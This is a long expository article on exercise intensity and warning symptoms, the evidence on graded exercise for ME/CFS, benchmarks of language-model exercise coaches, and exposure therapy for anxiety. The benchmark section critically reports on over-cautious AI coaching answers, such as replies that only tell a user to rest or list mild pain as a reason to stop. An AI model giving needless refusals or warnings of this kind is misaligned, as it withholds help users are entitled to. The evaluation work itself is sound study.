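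Users who want exercise to feel pleasant need not give up hard work altogether. In a trial that Jones and colleagues summarise, people alternated between the highest and lowest intensities that still felt pleasant. They reached moderate-to-vigorous intensity and enjoyed it more than people doing standard high-intensity intervals. People also remembered a strength session more favourably when they started with the heaviest weights and moved to lighter ones than when they did the reverse.

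A trained runner on the fifth of six intervals has chosen a session that goes above the threshold, so feeling awful near the end is normal. If their pace is holding and their breathing settles between efforts, "one more" is sensible advice. If each repetition is slower than the last and their form is getting worse, a sixth will mostly add fatigue. Some people also feel compelled to exercise, as in some eating disorders, and their willingness to continue is not evidence that they should.

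### Symptoms that end a session

A few symptoms call for stopping however hard or easy the effort feels.

| Symptom | What may be happening | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure, tightness or pain in the chest, sometimes spreading to the arm, jaw or back | Too little blood is reaching the heart muscle | Stop and call an ambulance |
| Fainting during exertion | A dangerous heart rhythm, or an obstruction to blood flow | Stop and get emergency care |
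| Confusion, odd behaviour or collapse in the heat | Heat stroke, in which the body's temperature rises high enough to affect the brain | Call an ambulance and start cooling at once, ideally in cold water |
| Dark, cola-coloured urine after extreme effort, often with severe muscle pain or weakness | Rhabdomyolysis: damaged muscle releases a protein that can injure the kidneys | Go to hospital the same day for blood and urine tests |

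Fainting just after stopping exercise is often caused by blood pooling in the legs once they stop moving, which is less dangerous than other possible causes. The fainting still warrants a medical check, particularly if it happens again or comes with chest pain or palpitations. Confusion in a long race can also come from drinking so much water that the blood's sodium falls, in which case advice to drink more is dangerous.

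A person with heat stroke may insist that they are fine. If a runner's messages stop making sense on a hot day, a coach should tell them to get help from whoever is nearest instead of asking them to rate their confusion.

These emergencies are rare. The American College of Cardiology's *Sudden Cardiac Arrest Survival Varies by Race in Young Athletes* (2025) describes a study that found 176 cardiac arrests and 59 deaths among about 29 million runners in US marathons and half-marathons from 2010 to 2023. That is about one arrest per 166,000 finishers and one death per 500,000. Coronary artery disease, the narrowing of the arteries that supply the heart, accounted for just over half of the cases with a known cause. The rate was 1.12 arrests per 100,000 for men and 0.19 for women, according to HealthDay, and marathons had about twice the rate of half-marathons.

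The rate of cardiac arrest in races had barely changed since the previous decade, but the proportion of victims who died had fallen from 71% to 34%, probably because of rapid help. Someone who collapses on a solo run has no medical tent nearby, so their chance of survival is lower than in a race.

*Protecting the Heart in Motion* summarises a study of male American doctors in which sudden cardiac death was 16.9 times as likely during and just after vigorous exertion as at other times. Both risks were very small, however, and the original paper, by Albert and colleagues in 2000, put the absolute risk at about one death per 1.5 million bouts of exertion. *Prevention of Sudden Death in Sports* reports another study that found only a threefold rise.

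*Vigorous exertion, regular exercise training, and the risk of sudden cardiac death*, a study of Swedish men who died suddenly from heart attacks, found that exertion raised the risk of sudden death less in regular exercisers. *The structural and functional aspects of exercise-induced cardiac remodeling* reports that the risk of a heart attack rises 5.9-fold in the hour after heavy exertion, with the greatest increase in people who are usually sedentary. An inactive 55-year-old therefore has a medical reason, as well as a psychological one, to build up gradually.

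Screening questionnaires check for the same symptoms before people start exercising. The PAR-Q+, widely used in gyms, opens with seven questions, including ones about chest pain at rest or during activity, and about losing balance from dizziness or losing consciousness in the past twelve months. People who answer "no" to all seven are cleared to exercise. Those who answer "yes" to any of them get more specific questions, and only some answers to those lead to advice to consult a professional.

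Earlier screening forms sent far too many people to a doctor. Whitfield and colleagues estimated in 2014 that one American questionnaire would have referred more than 90% of adults aged 40 or over, largely because it counted common risk factors such as age. The following year, the ACSM changed its advice to focus on symptoms, known disease, current activity and the intensity a person plans to reach. An AI coach can use the same criteria. It doesn't need to attach a heart warning to every hard session, but if a user reports new chest pressure, it should give that more weight than the low average risk, which comes mostly from people without symptoms.

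### How far is too far in one run

A runner may feel no warning during the run that causes an overuse injury. Runners have traditionally tried to avoid these injuries by increasing their weekly distance slowly, often by no more than 10% a week. Many watches and apps use a related figure, the *acute:chronic workload ratio*, which compares the latest week's workload with the average of the weeks before it.

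Frandsen, Hulme and colleagues (2025), in *How much running is too much?*, tested these rules against a simpler one. They used Garmin watch data to follow 5,205 adult runners for up to 18 months and 588,071 runs. Of these runners, 1,820 reported a running-related injury, mostly from overuse. The researchers compared the distance of each run with the longest run of the previous 30 days. The reference group was runs no more than 10% longer than that longest run.

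| Distance beyond the longest run of the past 30 days | Overuse injury rate relative to the reference group (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| More than 10%, up to 30% | 1.64 (1.31 to 2.05) |
| More than 30%, up to 100% | 1.52 (1.16 to 2.00) |
| More than 100% | 2.28 (1.50 to 3.48) |

Runs that more than doubled the recent longest distance had the highest injury rate, but the middle group had a slightly lower rate than the first. Changes in weekly distance had no relationship with injury, and larger increases in the acute:chronic ratio were associated with fewer injuries. *How much running is too much?*, a BMJ summary for clinicians by two members of the team, describes the ratio as having "no clear association" with injury, which understates the inverse relationship they found.

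A weekly total can hide a sudden jump in the length of a single run. For example, a runner might run 5 km four times in one week, then 3, 4, 4 and 11 km in the next. The weekly total rises by only 10%, from 20 to 22 km, but the last run is more than twice as long as any recent one. If the runner had instead added a fifth 5 km run, the total would have risen by 25%, but no run would have been longer than 5 km.

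The summary's claim that the findings overturn more than 20 years of research is too strong for one observational study, because runners who attempt a much longer run may also be training for a race, running faster or ignoring a minor pain. The data cover distance, so they can't show the effect of a sudden change in speed or hills. The result also doesn't show that a 9% increase is safe, because such runs were in the reference group. According to the summary, increases of 1 to 10% carry some risk.

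The absolute risk is also modest. Dividing all injuries by runs gives about 3 per 1,000 runs. Overuse injuries alone were fewer, so a 64% increase would bring their rate to no more than about 5 per 1,000. That risk is reasonable for an occasional long run that matters to someone, but not for one done on a whim every weekend. Injury is common over a longer period. In a related Garmin study, *Using Self‐Reported Training Characteristics*, 58% of runners had been injured by the time they had covered 1,000 km, and those with less than a year's experience were among the worst affected.

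An AI coach with access to a runner's watch can apply this finding more easily than a human trainer can. Suppose a runner's longest recent run is 10 km, and at 10 km they message the coach to say they feel great and want to run 14. The coach can tell them that 14 km would be a 40% jump and suggest stopping at 11. Without the distance history, encouraging them to continue would seem reasonable.

### When steady persistence may do harm

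Everything so far assumes that the body adapts if a person increases exercise slowly enough. This may be false for people with *post-exertional malaise*. Their symptoms get worse after physical or mental effort that would once have been trivial, usually hours or a day or two later, and can stay worse for days or weeks. Post-exertional malaise is the central feature of ME/CFS (myalgic encephalomyelitis, or chronic fatigue syndrome), and many people with long COVID have it too.

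Because the symptoms are delayed, most of the checks an exercise coach would use miss them. Someone may walk for ten minutes on Monday, rate the effort at 3 out of 10, talk easily and feel fine on Tuesday morning, then be unable to get out of bed on Wednesday. A coach that asked only on Tuesday would conclude that the walk had gone well and suggest twelve minutes next time.

For years, a standard treatment for ME/CFS was *graded exercise therapy*, in which patients gradually increase their activity from a manageable baseline. Proponents believed that inactivity and fear of symptoms kept patients weak, and that gradual exercise could reverse this. The largest test, the British PACE trial (White and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2011), randomly assigned 641 patients to specialist medical care, either alone or combined with graded exercise, cognitive behavioural therapy or adaptive pacing, in which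 patients plan activity around their limited energy.

After a year, the exercise group scored 3.2 points better than the medical-care group on a 33-point fatigue scale and 9.4 points better on a 100-point scale of physical function. Pacing showed no advantage. Serious reactions to treatment occurred in 1 or 2% of each of the four groups. A later paper from the trial reported that 22% of the exercise group had recovered, compared with 7% of those who received medical care alone.

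Patients and independent researchers objected that participants knew which treatment they were getting, that the main outcomes were questionnaires, and that therapists encouraged participants to see their symptoms as reversible, which could change their answers without changing their health. The more objective measures improved much less. The exercise group walked about 35 metres further in six minutes than the medical-care group, and fitness on a step test did not improve.

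The investigators had also loosened their definitions after the trial began. Patients could enter with a physical function score of 65, and the revised recovery threshold was 60, so a patient could get worse and still pass that part of the definition. When Wilshire and colleagues applied the original definition to the trial's data, the recovery rate fell to 4% with exercise and 3% with medical care alone. They also noted that the entry criteria did not require post-exertional malaise.

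The PACE investigators replied that they had made the changes before examining the outcome data and with the approval of their oversight committees, and that recovery has no agreed definition. They also said that results were similar in the subgroups who met stricter definitions of the illness. Even under the original definition of improvement, 21% improved with exercise and 10% with medical care alone. At a follow-up about two and a half years after the start, the groups no longer differed. The investigators took this to mean that the gains had lasted while the other groups caught up, with some people in those groups having received extra therapy.

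The reply about timing answers the suspicion that the investigators chose thresholds to fit their results. But the recovery figure is still unsound, because the definition let someone count as recovered on a scale while getting worse on it, which is a flaw no matter when the definition was written. The remaining evidence is a modest average improvement on questionnaires, in a group that may have included many people without post-exertional malaise.

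In 2021, the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) reversed its earlier support for graded exercise for ME/CFS. It now tells clinicians not to offer people with the condition exercise as a cure, or any programme with fixed increases in activity. It recommends managing activity within the person's energy limit. People who want to do more can try a personalised programme overseen by a physiotherapist from a specialist ME/CFS team.

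Three committee members left shortly before NICE published the guideline, and in 2023 a group of specialists, including PACE investigators, accused NICE of mishandling the evidence. They said, among other things, that "fixed" misdescribes the treatment because therapists negotiate the increases with each patient. NICE rejected the criticisms. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews, had concluded in 2019 that exercise probably reduces fatigue in the short term. In December 2024 it abandoned a planned replacement for that review and left the existing one in place. Going into 2026, clinicians could therefore still cite NICE against graded exercise and Cochrane partly in its favour.

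The evidence of harm is also weak, but hard to dismiss. In a 2019 survey by Oxford Brookes University for a group of ME charities, about two-thirds of those who had tried graded exercise said their physical health got worse, though people with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond. In 2024, Appelman and colleagues took muscle samples from 25 people with long COVID and post-exertional malaise before and after a maximal cycling test. They found more signs of muscle damage than in healthy controls. A maximal test is far harder than a ten-minute walk, but fear of exercise does not easily explain the finding.

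Long COVID covers several conditions, which makes it harder to decide when to encourage exercise. In the British REGAIN trial of 585 people who had been in hospital with COVID, an eight-week online programme of exercise and psychological support improved quality of life modestly more than a single advice session did. Many of the participants were probably recovering from severe illness and bed rest, for which gradual exercise makes sense. Their results don't apply to someone who crashes two days after a walk.

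An AI coach should therefore ask about delayed crashes before giving anyone with unexplained fatigue or lasting symptoms after an infection a plan that gets harder each week. Sore thighs two days after a first session of squats are normal, but flu-like symptoms, muddled thinking and exhaustion out of proportion to the effort are much more worrying. If the person describes those symptoms, the coach should drop the planned increases, help them stay within what they can do without a crash, and suggest specialist assessment. Even if the PACE investigators are right about the average patient, their therapists could adjust the treatment when someone deteriorated, which isn't possible with a weekly template.

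### How AI exercise coaches perform

*MoveBench* (Li, Bian and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models as exercise coaches, asking them to write training plans, interpret exercise data and answer questions about sport and health. The researchers work at Keep, a Chinese fitness company, and a sports university in Beijing. A language model drafted the questions and experts checked them, leaving 809 (310 multiple choice and 499 open-ended).

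Three other language models score each open answer against a list of criteria. The combined score is a weighted average, with 35% each for the Gemini and Claude judges and 30% for GPT. Each judge also checks whether the answer crosses a safety "redline", and the answer gets zero if at least two judges flag it. For example, a plan that receives 20, 18 and 21 points out of 23 scores 19.6 if one judge flags it as unsafe and zero if two do.

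Overall scores were high, from 0.875 for GPT-6 to 0.943 for Claude 4.6 Opus. Every model answered all of its scored single-choice questions correctly, which suggests they handle textbook material well. Scores on open answers were lower, from 0.812 to 0.917.

The ranking deserves little weight. On a sample of 300 criteria, the judges agreed with the experts' consensus reference only 62 to 76% of the time. Individual experts, whose own ratings had helped create the reference, agreed with it 81 to 86% of the time. When GPT-5.2, one of the judges, scored three times, its average ranged from 0.756 to 0.969, a wider spread than the gap between the best and worst models. GPT-5.2 was also one of the ranked models and came second.

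The safety rule's redlines cover encouraging a user to continue despite increasing joint pain, making medical claims beyond a coach's role, and inventing physiology, but none covers telling a healthy person to stop. The scoring does penalize blatant over-caution, however. In the example that Li and colleagues print, a woman with mild joint discomfort wants a very gentle session of six to ten minutes. A reply that simply told her to rest would lose most of the 23 points because it would contain no plan.

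A response can earn points for subtler over-caution. One criterion in that example requires stop conditions and lists pain among the symptoms for which the user should "cease immediately". The woman already has some discomfort, so if she took this advice literally, she might not start her session. The advice also conflicts with the pain-monitoring model, under which mild, stable pain is acceptable. A developer who trained a coach to do well on criteria like this could make it more over-cautious without seeing its score drop.

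A fairer test would pair cases that differ in one detail. In one version, the woman's knee has ached at 2 out of 10 for a month and settles after walking. In the other, it has swollen since yesterday. To get full marks, the coach would have to encourage her to walk in the first case and advise against it in the second.

Benchmarks of this kind also cannot show whether anyone exercises more. *Bloom* (Jörke, Chung and colleagues, 2025) tested that in a four-week field study of 54 people. Bloom is an iPhone app from Stanford University with goals, activity tracking, reminders and a lock-screen garden that changes with the user's progress. Half of its design comes from older behaviour-change apps, and the new part is Beebo, a coach built on a language model. Beebo asks about the user's motives and obstacles, then agrees a weekly plan with them. If the user meets the plan but is still below recommended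 activity levels, Beebo suggests a little more the next week. If the user misses it, the two discuss what got in the way and revise the plan if necessary.

The study randomly assigned participants to the full app or a version without the language model. Activity rose in both groups, and the proportion reaching the recommended 150 minutes a week doubled, with no significant difference between the groups. Because everyone received an app, the study cannot separate the effect of the apps from the effect of joining a study. With only 27 people in each group, it could reliably detect only a difference of at least about three-quarters of a standard deviation, so it could easily have missed a modest advantage for Beebo.

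People with the language model did believe more strongly that their activity was doing them good, enjoy it more and treat themselves more kindly when they missed a goal. They also spent more than five times as long in the app. Jörke and colleagues suggest that such changes in attitude may come before lasting changes in behaviour, which fits the evidence that people return to exercise they enjoy. The four-week trial was too short to test this, and a longer one would need to record injuries as well as minutes of activity.

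## Fear in exposure therapy

The person in the opening section wants to wash ten minutes after touching a toilet door handle, and the relief from washing helps keep the fear going. The psychologist O. Hobart Mowrer explained this with a two-factor model, which, according to Foa (2011), greatly influenced how clinicians understand anxiety disorders. A person first learns to fear something by associating it with harm. Each escape then brings relief, which makes escape more likely next time. Someone who always washes also never finds out what would have happened if they hadn't.

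Exposure therapy is meant to interrupt this pattern. The person may face the real thing, a vivid memory, a virtual-reality scene or a bodily sensation such as a racing heart. The setting has to be objectively safe. *Support on four paws*, a trial protocol for treating spider phobia, includes this condition in its definition of exposure.

Exposure therapy helps many people. *Emotional Processing of Fear* (Foa and Kozak, 1986) reported long-term improvement in about 75% of people with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) or agoraphobia, a fear of places that seem hard to escape. But according to *Maximizing expectancy violation and exposure outcomes in patients with PTSD* (Kooistra, Schoorl and colleagues, 2025), roughly 30% of patients with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) still have clinical-level symptoms after exposure therapy. Partly because of these failures, researchers still argue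 about how exposure works.

### Two accounts of why exposure works

In their account of *emotional processing*, Foa and Kozak describe fear as a network in memory that links a situation (touching a door handle), the person's responses (a pounding heart, an urge to wash) and a meaning ("this will make me ill"). To change the network, an exposure has to activate it and then supply information that contradicts it. Foa and Kozak looked for three signs that this was happening: fear rises at the start, falls during the session, and starts lower at the next one.

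This account implies that long sessions work better. In one study of people with agoraphobia or OCD, anxiety rose, levelled off and began to fall only after about 50 minutes. In another, people afraid of public speaking imagined giving a speech. Their anxiety began to fall after 25 minutes if they continued without a break, but kept climbing if they did two 25-minute sessions separated by a rest. Someone who leaves the toilet door after ten minutes may therefore leave while their fear is still rising.

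In *Maximizing exposure therapy*, Craske, Treanor and colleagues (2014) set out a rival account called *inhibitory learning*. They argue that exposure teaches the person a second link, between the handle and nothing bad happening, which competes with the link between the handle and illness but does not erase it. This would explain why fear can come back after months without practice, in a new place, or after an unrelated upset. The aim of exposure is then to make the new link strong and easy to recall in daily life.

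On this view, people learn most when events contradict a strong expectation. The idea comes from a rule that the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972. In simplified form:

*change in expectation = learning rate × (what happened − what the person expected)*

Suppose someone thinks a disaster is 80% likely, and it doesn't happen. With a learning rate of 0.65, their expectation falls by 65% of the gap between 80% and 0, or 52 points, to 28%. A second uneventful attempt would lower it to about 10%. The Association for Psychological Science's *Exposure Therapy Challenges Patient Expectations* describes a study in which patients' learning rates averaged 0.65, though individuals differed considerably.

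A surprise doesn't help if the person explains it away. A nervous speaker whose audience listens kindly may conclude that the audience was only being polite. In an analysis of 8,484 exposure exercises that Kooistra and colleagues cite, patients did better when their expectations changed, but the size of the surprise did not predict improvement. *Positive and negative affect influence learning during exposure therapy* (Rosenberg, Treanor and colleagues, 2026) found that people with more negative moods revised their strongest fears less after an exposure. The analysis included only 41 people in the relevant group, so the finding needs repeating.

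### Must fear fall before the exercise ends?

The two accounts would have a coach give different advice. Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, compared a treatment based on each in adults with social anxiety or panic disorder. Rosenberg and colleagues describe the rules:

| | Fear reduction | Inhibitory learning |
|---|---|---|
| What the person rates | How afraid they are | How likely the feared outcome is |
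| When an exposure ends | Fear has halved, or 45 minutes have passed | The prediction has had a proper test |
| Homework | Exactly the same exercise | The same prediction in varied situations |

Simply Psychology's *New Exposure Therapy Focus Improves Anxiety Treatment* reports that the two treatments did equally well on the primary outcomes among the 89 participants. Immediately after treatment, 43% of the inhibitory-learning group had made a clinically significant improvement in self-reported anxiety, compared with 13% of the fear-reduction group. This was a secondary result, so it is a reason to run another trial more than a reason to conclude that one treatment is better. The difference in exposure time is more useful to a coach. The inhibitory-learning group spent about 11 minutes per session in exposure and the fear-reduction group about 28, so waiting for fear to halve took longer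 without improving the main results.

Most other trials have found no clear difference between the approaches. *Great expectations*, Kooistra's doctoral thesis (2026), lists nine experiments since 2014 and concludes that none showed better symptom reduction from inhibitory-learning strategies. This slightly understates the evidence for the strategies, because the thesis's own table marks two of the experiments as partly favourable. One result went against the strategies, with small steps producing less surprise than large ones but a greater decline in symptoms among 50 young people with phobias. In the trial by Kooistra and colleagues, 60 patients with PTSD had a single 90-minute session, and those who tested explicit predictions did no better than the others a week later. That trial could reliably detect only a large difference. *Traditional Exposure Therapy Versus the Inhibitory Learning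 Approach* (Nadel, Rogers and colleagues, 2025), a much larger comparison of 1,328 people with OCD, also found no significant difference in response rates.

It is also uncertain whether falling fear is a sign of success. Craske, Kircanski and colleagues (2008), in *Optimizing inhibitory learning during exposure therapy*, argued that neither the drop in fear nor its final level predicts the outcome. But Elsner, Jacobi and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanisms of exposure and response prevention in obsessive-compulsive disorder*, found that the drop sometimes does. Among 110 patients whose first exposures lasted exactly 45 minutes, whatever their fear level, a larger drop in distress during the first session predicted a larger improvement in symptoms. The gap between expected and actual distress predicted whether patients reached remission.

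Making an exposure as frightening as possible does not seem to help. Richter, Hamm and colleagues, in *Instructed increase in fear activation during exposure exercises*, treated 124 people with panic disorder and agoraphobia. Half had to raise their fear whenever it began to fall, for example by hyperventilating on a bus. This group did worse than the other half on two of the four main measures after treatment, but the groups were level four months later. Richter and colleagues note that later versions of emotional processing theory put less weight on fear falling within a session and more on information that contradicts the fear, which brings the two accounts closer together.

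A coach can therefore tell the person at the toilet door that they do not need to feel calm by the end of the hour. If they leave on time with distress still at 60 out of 100, the exercise may have worked. But if they leave after ten minutes because distress has reached 85, they will not yet have tested what they feared.

### One exposure, step by step

Suppose the person and their therapist have agreed on four tasks and guessed how distressing each would be, from 0 (no distress) to 100 (the worst imaginable).

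| Task, without washing afterwards | Expected distress |
|---|---|
| Touch the front door at home and wait 30 minutes | 30 |
| Touch a café door handle and wait an hour | 50 |
| Touch a public toilet door handle and wait an hour | 70 |
| Touch the toilet handle, then a sleeve and phone, and wait an hour | 85 |

The wait ends before a meal because washing before eating is ordinary hygiene. The person has done the first two tasks and is ready for the third. Under the older approach, they would repeat each task until it caused little fear. Craske and colleagues often take tasks out of order, though they usually start with something easier so that people don't refuse treatment.

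**Stating a prediction.** The therapist asks what the person thinks will happen. "I'll be anxious" is too vague, because anxiety is likely and would prove nothing. "I'll get ill" is hard to test within an hour, and checking for symptoms all week could become another ritual. Elsner and colleagues avoided testing feared events partly for this reason. The person eventually says, "The anxiety will build until I lose control and can't do anything except wash," and gives it an 80% chance. Kooistra and colleagues tested similar fears by asking patients to complete a simple task. To test this one, the person agrees to write a short email to a friend after half an hour.

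An exposure exercise has to last long enough for the person to expect the harm they fear. Craske and colleagues describe Roberto, a father with unwanted images of suffocating his newborn son. He believed he would never harm a child, but was 80% certain he would try to harm his son if he rested a hand on the sleeping baby's neck for ten minutes. His therapist chose ten minutes because a shorter time did not raise his expectation of harm. The exercise depended on a clinician's judgement that the images were obsessions rather than intentions, so an AI coach should not set it up from a typed description.

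**Dropping safety behaviours.** The person normally carries hand gel, holds the "dirty" hand away from their clothes and asks whoever is nearby whether they will be all right. For the exposure, they leave the gel at home, let the hand rest normally and agree not to ask for reassurance during the hour.

The person touches the handle and rates their distress every few minutes. The rating starts at 70 and reaches 85 at ten minutes, when they say they want to leave. The therapist might answer, "You're at 85, and you predicted you'd lose control. Has that happened?" The person is still free to stop, but decides to stay. At thirty minutes they write the email with their distress at 75, and by the end of the hour it is 55.

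After the exposure, the therapist asks what the person feared, what actually happened, what surprised them and what they learned. The person did want to wash for most of the hour, but they wrote a coherent email. They now put the chance of losing control next time at 35%. If they attribute the result to the therapist's presence, they should do the next exposure alone. If they say the toilet looked unusually clean, they can try a different one.

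Some fears cannot be tested this way. *Extinction and beyond* describes treating people with OCD who fear going to hell after they die. No exposure can disprove this fear, but these patients can still improve by repeatedly facing the thought without praying for forgiveness. Foa and Kozak's emphasis on fear wearing off seems to fit these cases better than an emphasis on disproving the patient's prediction.

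### Reassurance and other safety behaviours

After using a safety behaviour, a person can always credit it with preventing disaster. *Exposure to exposure*, a protocol for training therapists, calls the result a "near miss" feeling. The person at the toilet door who uses hand gel after ten minutes may think they only just avoided illness.

Reassurance from a coach can have the same effect. In the full Rescorla–Wagner rule, a person's expectation is the sum of what everything present leads them to expect. Suppose the door handle adds 80 points of expected disaster and a coach's "you'll be fine" subtracts 60. The person expects 20, and nothing bad happens. At the earlier learning rate, the handle loses only 13 points, so the person starts at 67 the next time they touch it without the coach. If the coach hadn't reassured them, they would have started at 28. The numbers are illustrative, but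 they show how someone can get through an exposure comfortably and learn little from it.

Reassurance also brings relief, so people tend to ask for it again. Roberto often asked his wife to describe what a good father he was. Even her presence lowered his expectation that he would hurt the children, so he did his exposures without her.

The direct evidence about reassurance is weaker than the theory. *Optimising Exposure for Children and Adolescents with Anxiety, OCD and PTSD*, a systematic review, describes one study in which children who sought more safety during exposure, including by repeatedly asking for reassurance, improved less. The association was medium-sized, but the most anxious children may both ask for more reassurance and recover more slowly. Two experiments on spider phobia and claustrophobia, cited by Kooistra and colleagues, found no harm from challenging people's predictions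 before exposure. *Cognitive restructuring before exposure therapy* (2025), a study of public-speaking anxiety, found a modest advantage in challenging predictions afterwards instead.

A coach can still explain beforehand what the exercise involves and why the risk is ordinary. If the person asks for the fourth time whether the handle was safe, another estimate of the germs is unlikely to teach them anything, so the coach could acknowledge the urge to ask and return to what they predicted would happen. If the person reports something new, such as a burning sensation on the skin, the coach should always give a proper answer.

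Distraction can also interfere with exposure. In an experiment that Foa and Kozak describe, people with OCD held an object they considered contaminated while either playing a video game or talking about how it felt. Fear fell in both groups, but by the next day it had returned in those who had played the game. Later evidence is mixed. Craske and colleagues cite a meta-analysis on phobias in which interactive distraction over repeated exposures sometimes worked better than close attention.

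Studies of other safety behaviours have also had mixed results. Earlier experiments found that exposure worked less well when people had them available, and that telling people to drop them helped. But in a study of contamination fears that Craske and colleagues cite, people who used hygienic wipes after exposures had no more return of fear than people who didn't. Kooistra's thesis describes a trial by Blakey and colleagues in which 60 adults with spider phobia either gave up all safety behaviours or used some judiciously. Fear fell by similar amounts in both groups, and participants found the two versions equally acceptable. The finding on acceptability weakens the usual argument for allowing safety behaviours, that they make treatment easier to accept.

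Craske and colleagues suggest that the effect of a safety behaviour depends on how much it lowers the expectation of harm. Wiping after an hour's wait may matter little, whereas wiping every two minutes would prevent the person from testing that expectation. They would remove safety behaviours at once if the person is willing, and otherwise phase them out to keep the person in treatment. This seems a sensible rule for a coach, since someone who touches the handle with gel in their pocket has at least started the exposure.

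Relaxation is also disputed. Psychiatric Times warns that relaxation exercises and short-acting sedatives taken as needed may weaken exposure in panic disorder, where people have to learn that the bodily sensations are tolerable. But Foa and Kozak describe people with speech phobia who benefited more from exposure when they relaxed first. The prescriber should decide on any change to a prescribed sedative, because stopping some sedatives suddenly is dangerous.

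### Feared movements in chronic pain

Some people with long-standing back pain are afraid to bend or lift. In their *fear-avoidance model*, the psychologists Johan Vlaeyen and Steven Linton described how this fear can prolong disability. A person who thinks pain means serious damage comes to fear and avoid movement. Inactivity then leaves them weaker and often low in mood, which makes the pain harder to bear and seems to confirm that the back is fragile. Someone who finds the pain less threatening gradually returns to normal activity.

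Vlaeyen and colleagues adapted graded exposure to break this cycle. *Is exposure in vivo cost-effective for chronic low back pain?* describes a programme of 16 one-hour sessions. The patient first sorts photographs of daily activities by how harmful they seem. A rehabilitation physician and therapists then explain that protecting the back may have helped just after the injury but now makes the problem worse. The patient then works through the feared activities. For example, someone who predicts that lifting a shopping bag will make their back "give way" might lift one and see whether they can still walk across the room.

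Graded exposure differs from the pain-monitoring model, in which pain scores determine the load. A lift may hurt and still disprove the patient's prediction of harm. Graded exposure also differs from *graded activity*, in which patients follow quotas that rise on a schedule, whatever their pain. According to *The Effects of Virtual Immersive Gaming to Optimize Recovery (VIGOR)*, graded activity aims to restore function, while graded exposure targets the fear and the expectation of harm.

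Early case studies were striking. In one by Vlaeyen and colleagues in 2001, four patients received both treatments in different orders, and their fear fell only during graded exposure. Three randomised trials in 2008 were less impressive:

| Trial | Patients | Comparison | Result for graded exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linton and colleagues | 46 | Waiting list, with usual care in both groups | Better function, but no clear advantage for fear or pain |
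| Woods and Asmundson | 44 | Graded activity or waiting list | Less fear than with graded activity, but no clear advantage for disability |
| Leeuw and colleagues | 85 | Graded activity | Activities seemed less harmful, but disability did not differ significantly |

Riecke, Holzapfel and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation and implementation of graded in vivo exposure*, wrote that these trials could not support the promising case studies. *EFFects of Exposure and Cognitive behavioral Therapy for chronic BACK pain ("EFFECT-BACK")*, a more recent protocol, calls the trials' effects positive but says that exposure did not beat graded activity on disability. Both descriptions are fair, since patients improved with exposure but generally did not end up less disabled than those who did graded activity.

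Riecke and colleagues planned a trial of 108 patients with back pain and a strong tendency to avoid movement, but the completed trial had 88. It compared 10 or 15 sessions of exposure with 15 sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy. According to the EFFECT-BACK protocol, exposure reduced movement-related disability more, while cognitive behavioural therapy improved coping strategies more. The trial also showed that psychologists could give exposure safely in an outpatient clinic. Its estimates are rough because each of the three groups had only about 30 patients.

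This makes graded exposure a reasonable choice for a coach when someone avoids a particular movement because they expect damage. If the person is just out of practice, a schedule of gradually longer walks may work as well. In both cases, somebody first has to rule out the neurological warning signs described earlier. *A Graded Exposure, Locomotion-Enabled Virtual Reality App During Walking and Reaching* lists low engagement and high dropout among the limits of graded exposure.

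### Harm, dropout and reasons to wait

Exposure is unpleasant by design, and some people temporarily get worse. In a 2002 study of 76 women with PTSD, Foa and colleagues found that about one in ten had a reliable increase in PTSD symptoms after they began recounting the trauma in detail. These women were no more likely than the others to drop out, and they benefited about as much in the end. Most findings of this kind come from screened patients with a trained therapist, so they are weaker evidence about someone following a chatbot's instructions alone.

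Dropout from exposure therapy is not clearly higher than from other active treatments. Hembree and colleagues pooled 25 PTSD trials in 2003 and found that about 21% of people left exposure therapy, compared with 22% for cognitive therapy or stress management and 11% for control conditions. But in a 2007 trial of female veterans and soldiers by Schnurr and colleagues, 38% dropped out of exposure therapy, compared with 21% for a therapy that focused on current problems.

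Trial figures can also leave out people who never start. In the OCD study by Elsner and colleagues, only 12 of the 203 participants failed to complete therapy, not counting those whose treatment departed from the protocol. But another 108 people had declined treatment between admission and the first session, mostly for unknown reasons.

Clinicians postpone or change exposure in several situations, most clearly when the danger is real. If a person fears going home because their partner hits them, the fear is accurate and they need help to get safe. Foa and Kozak point out that an experience consistent with a fear can strengthen it. The same applies to smaller risks, such as a dog that has already bitten someone. Before encouraging a person to stay in a situation, a coach should ask whether a reasonable person without the anxiety disorder would stay.

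When someone is at acute risk of suicide, their safety comes first. Rosenberg and colleagues report excluding people with suicidal thoughts or self-harm in the past year from their trial, while Richter and colleagues excluded only those with current suicidal intent. Evidence is therefore limited for people with such histories, but the exclusions don't prove that exposure would harm all of them. If someone tells a coach during an exercise that they want to die, the coach should end the exercise and help them reach crisis support.

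A person who *dissociates* feels detached from their body or surroundings and may lose track of where they are. This makes it hard for them to notice whether a prediction came true. In *Emotional Processing Theory*, Rauch and Foa discuss the related problem of overengagement, in which distress overwhelms the patient. Therapists often respond by having the patient open their eyes, speak in the past tense or describe the room. This kind of calming can help the patient learn, because it brings their attention back to what is happening. A tendency to dissociate does not rule out treatment. In a 2020 meta-analysis, Hoeboer and colleagues found that PTSD patients who dissociated more before psychotherapy benefited about as much from it as those who dissociated less.

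Physical illness can also matter, especially when an exercise deliberately produces symptoms. Richter and colleagues excluded people with severe heart, kidney or neurological disease. A coach should not ask someone who has had an unexplained fainting spell to hyperventilate.

No exposure should go ahead without consent. The person needs to know what they will do, for how long, and that they can stop. Craske and colleagues sometimes make the length of an exposure unpredictable, but only after the client has agreed to that approach. A coach can remind someone how long they agreed to stay, but it should not trick them into staying or shame them for leaving.

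### Therapists who hold back

Many therapists use exposure less than the evidence justifies. *Support on four paws* cites German data showing that fewer than half of behavioural treatments for anxiety disorders included it, and fewer than 30% of those for OCD. Surveys of therapists can show higher rates. In *Utilisation and predictors of use of exposure therapy*, 96% of Australian psychologists who often treated anxiety reported using exposure for anxiety, and 92% of those who often treated OCD reported using it for OCD. Those figures count any use of exposure, so they do not show how many clients received a full course.

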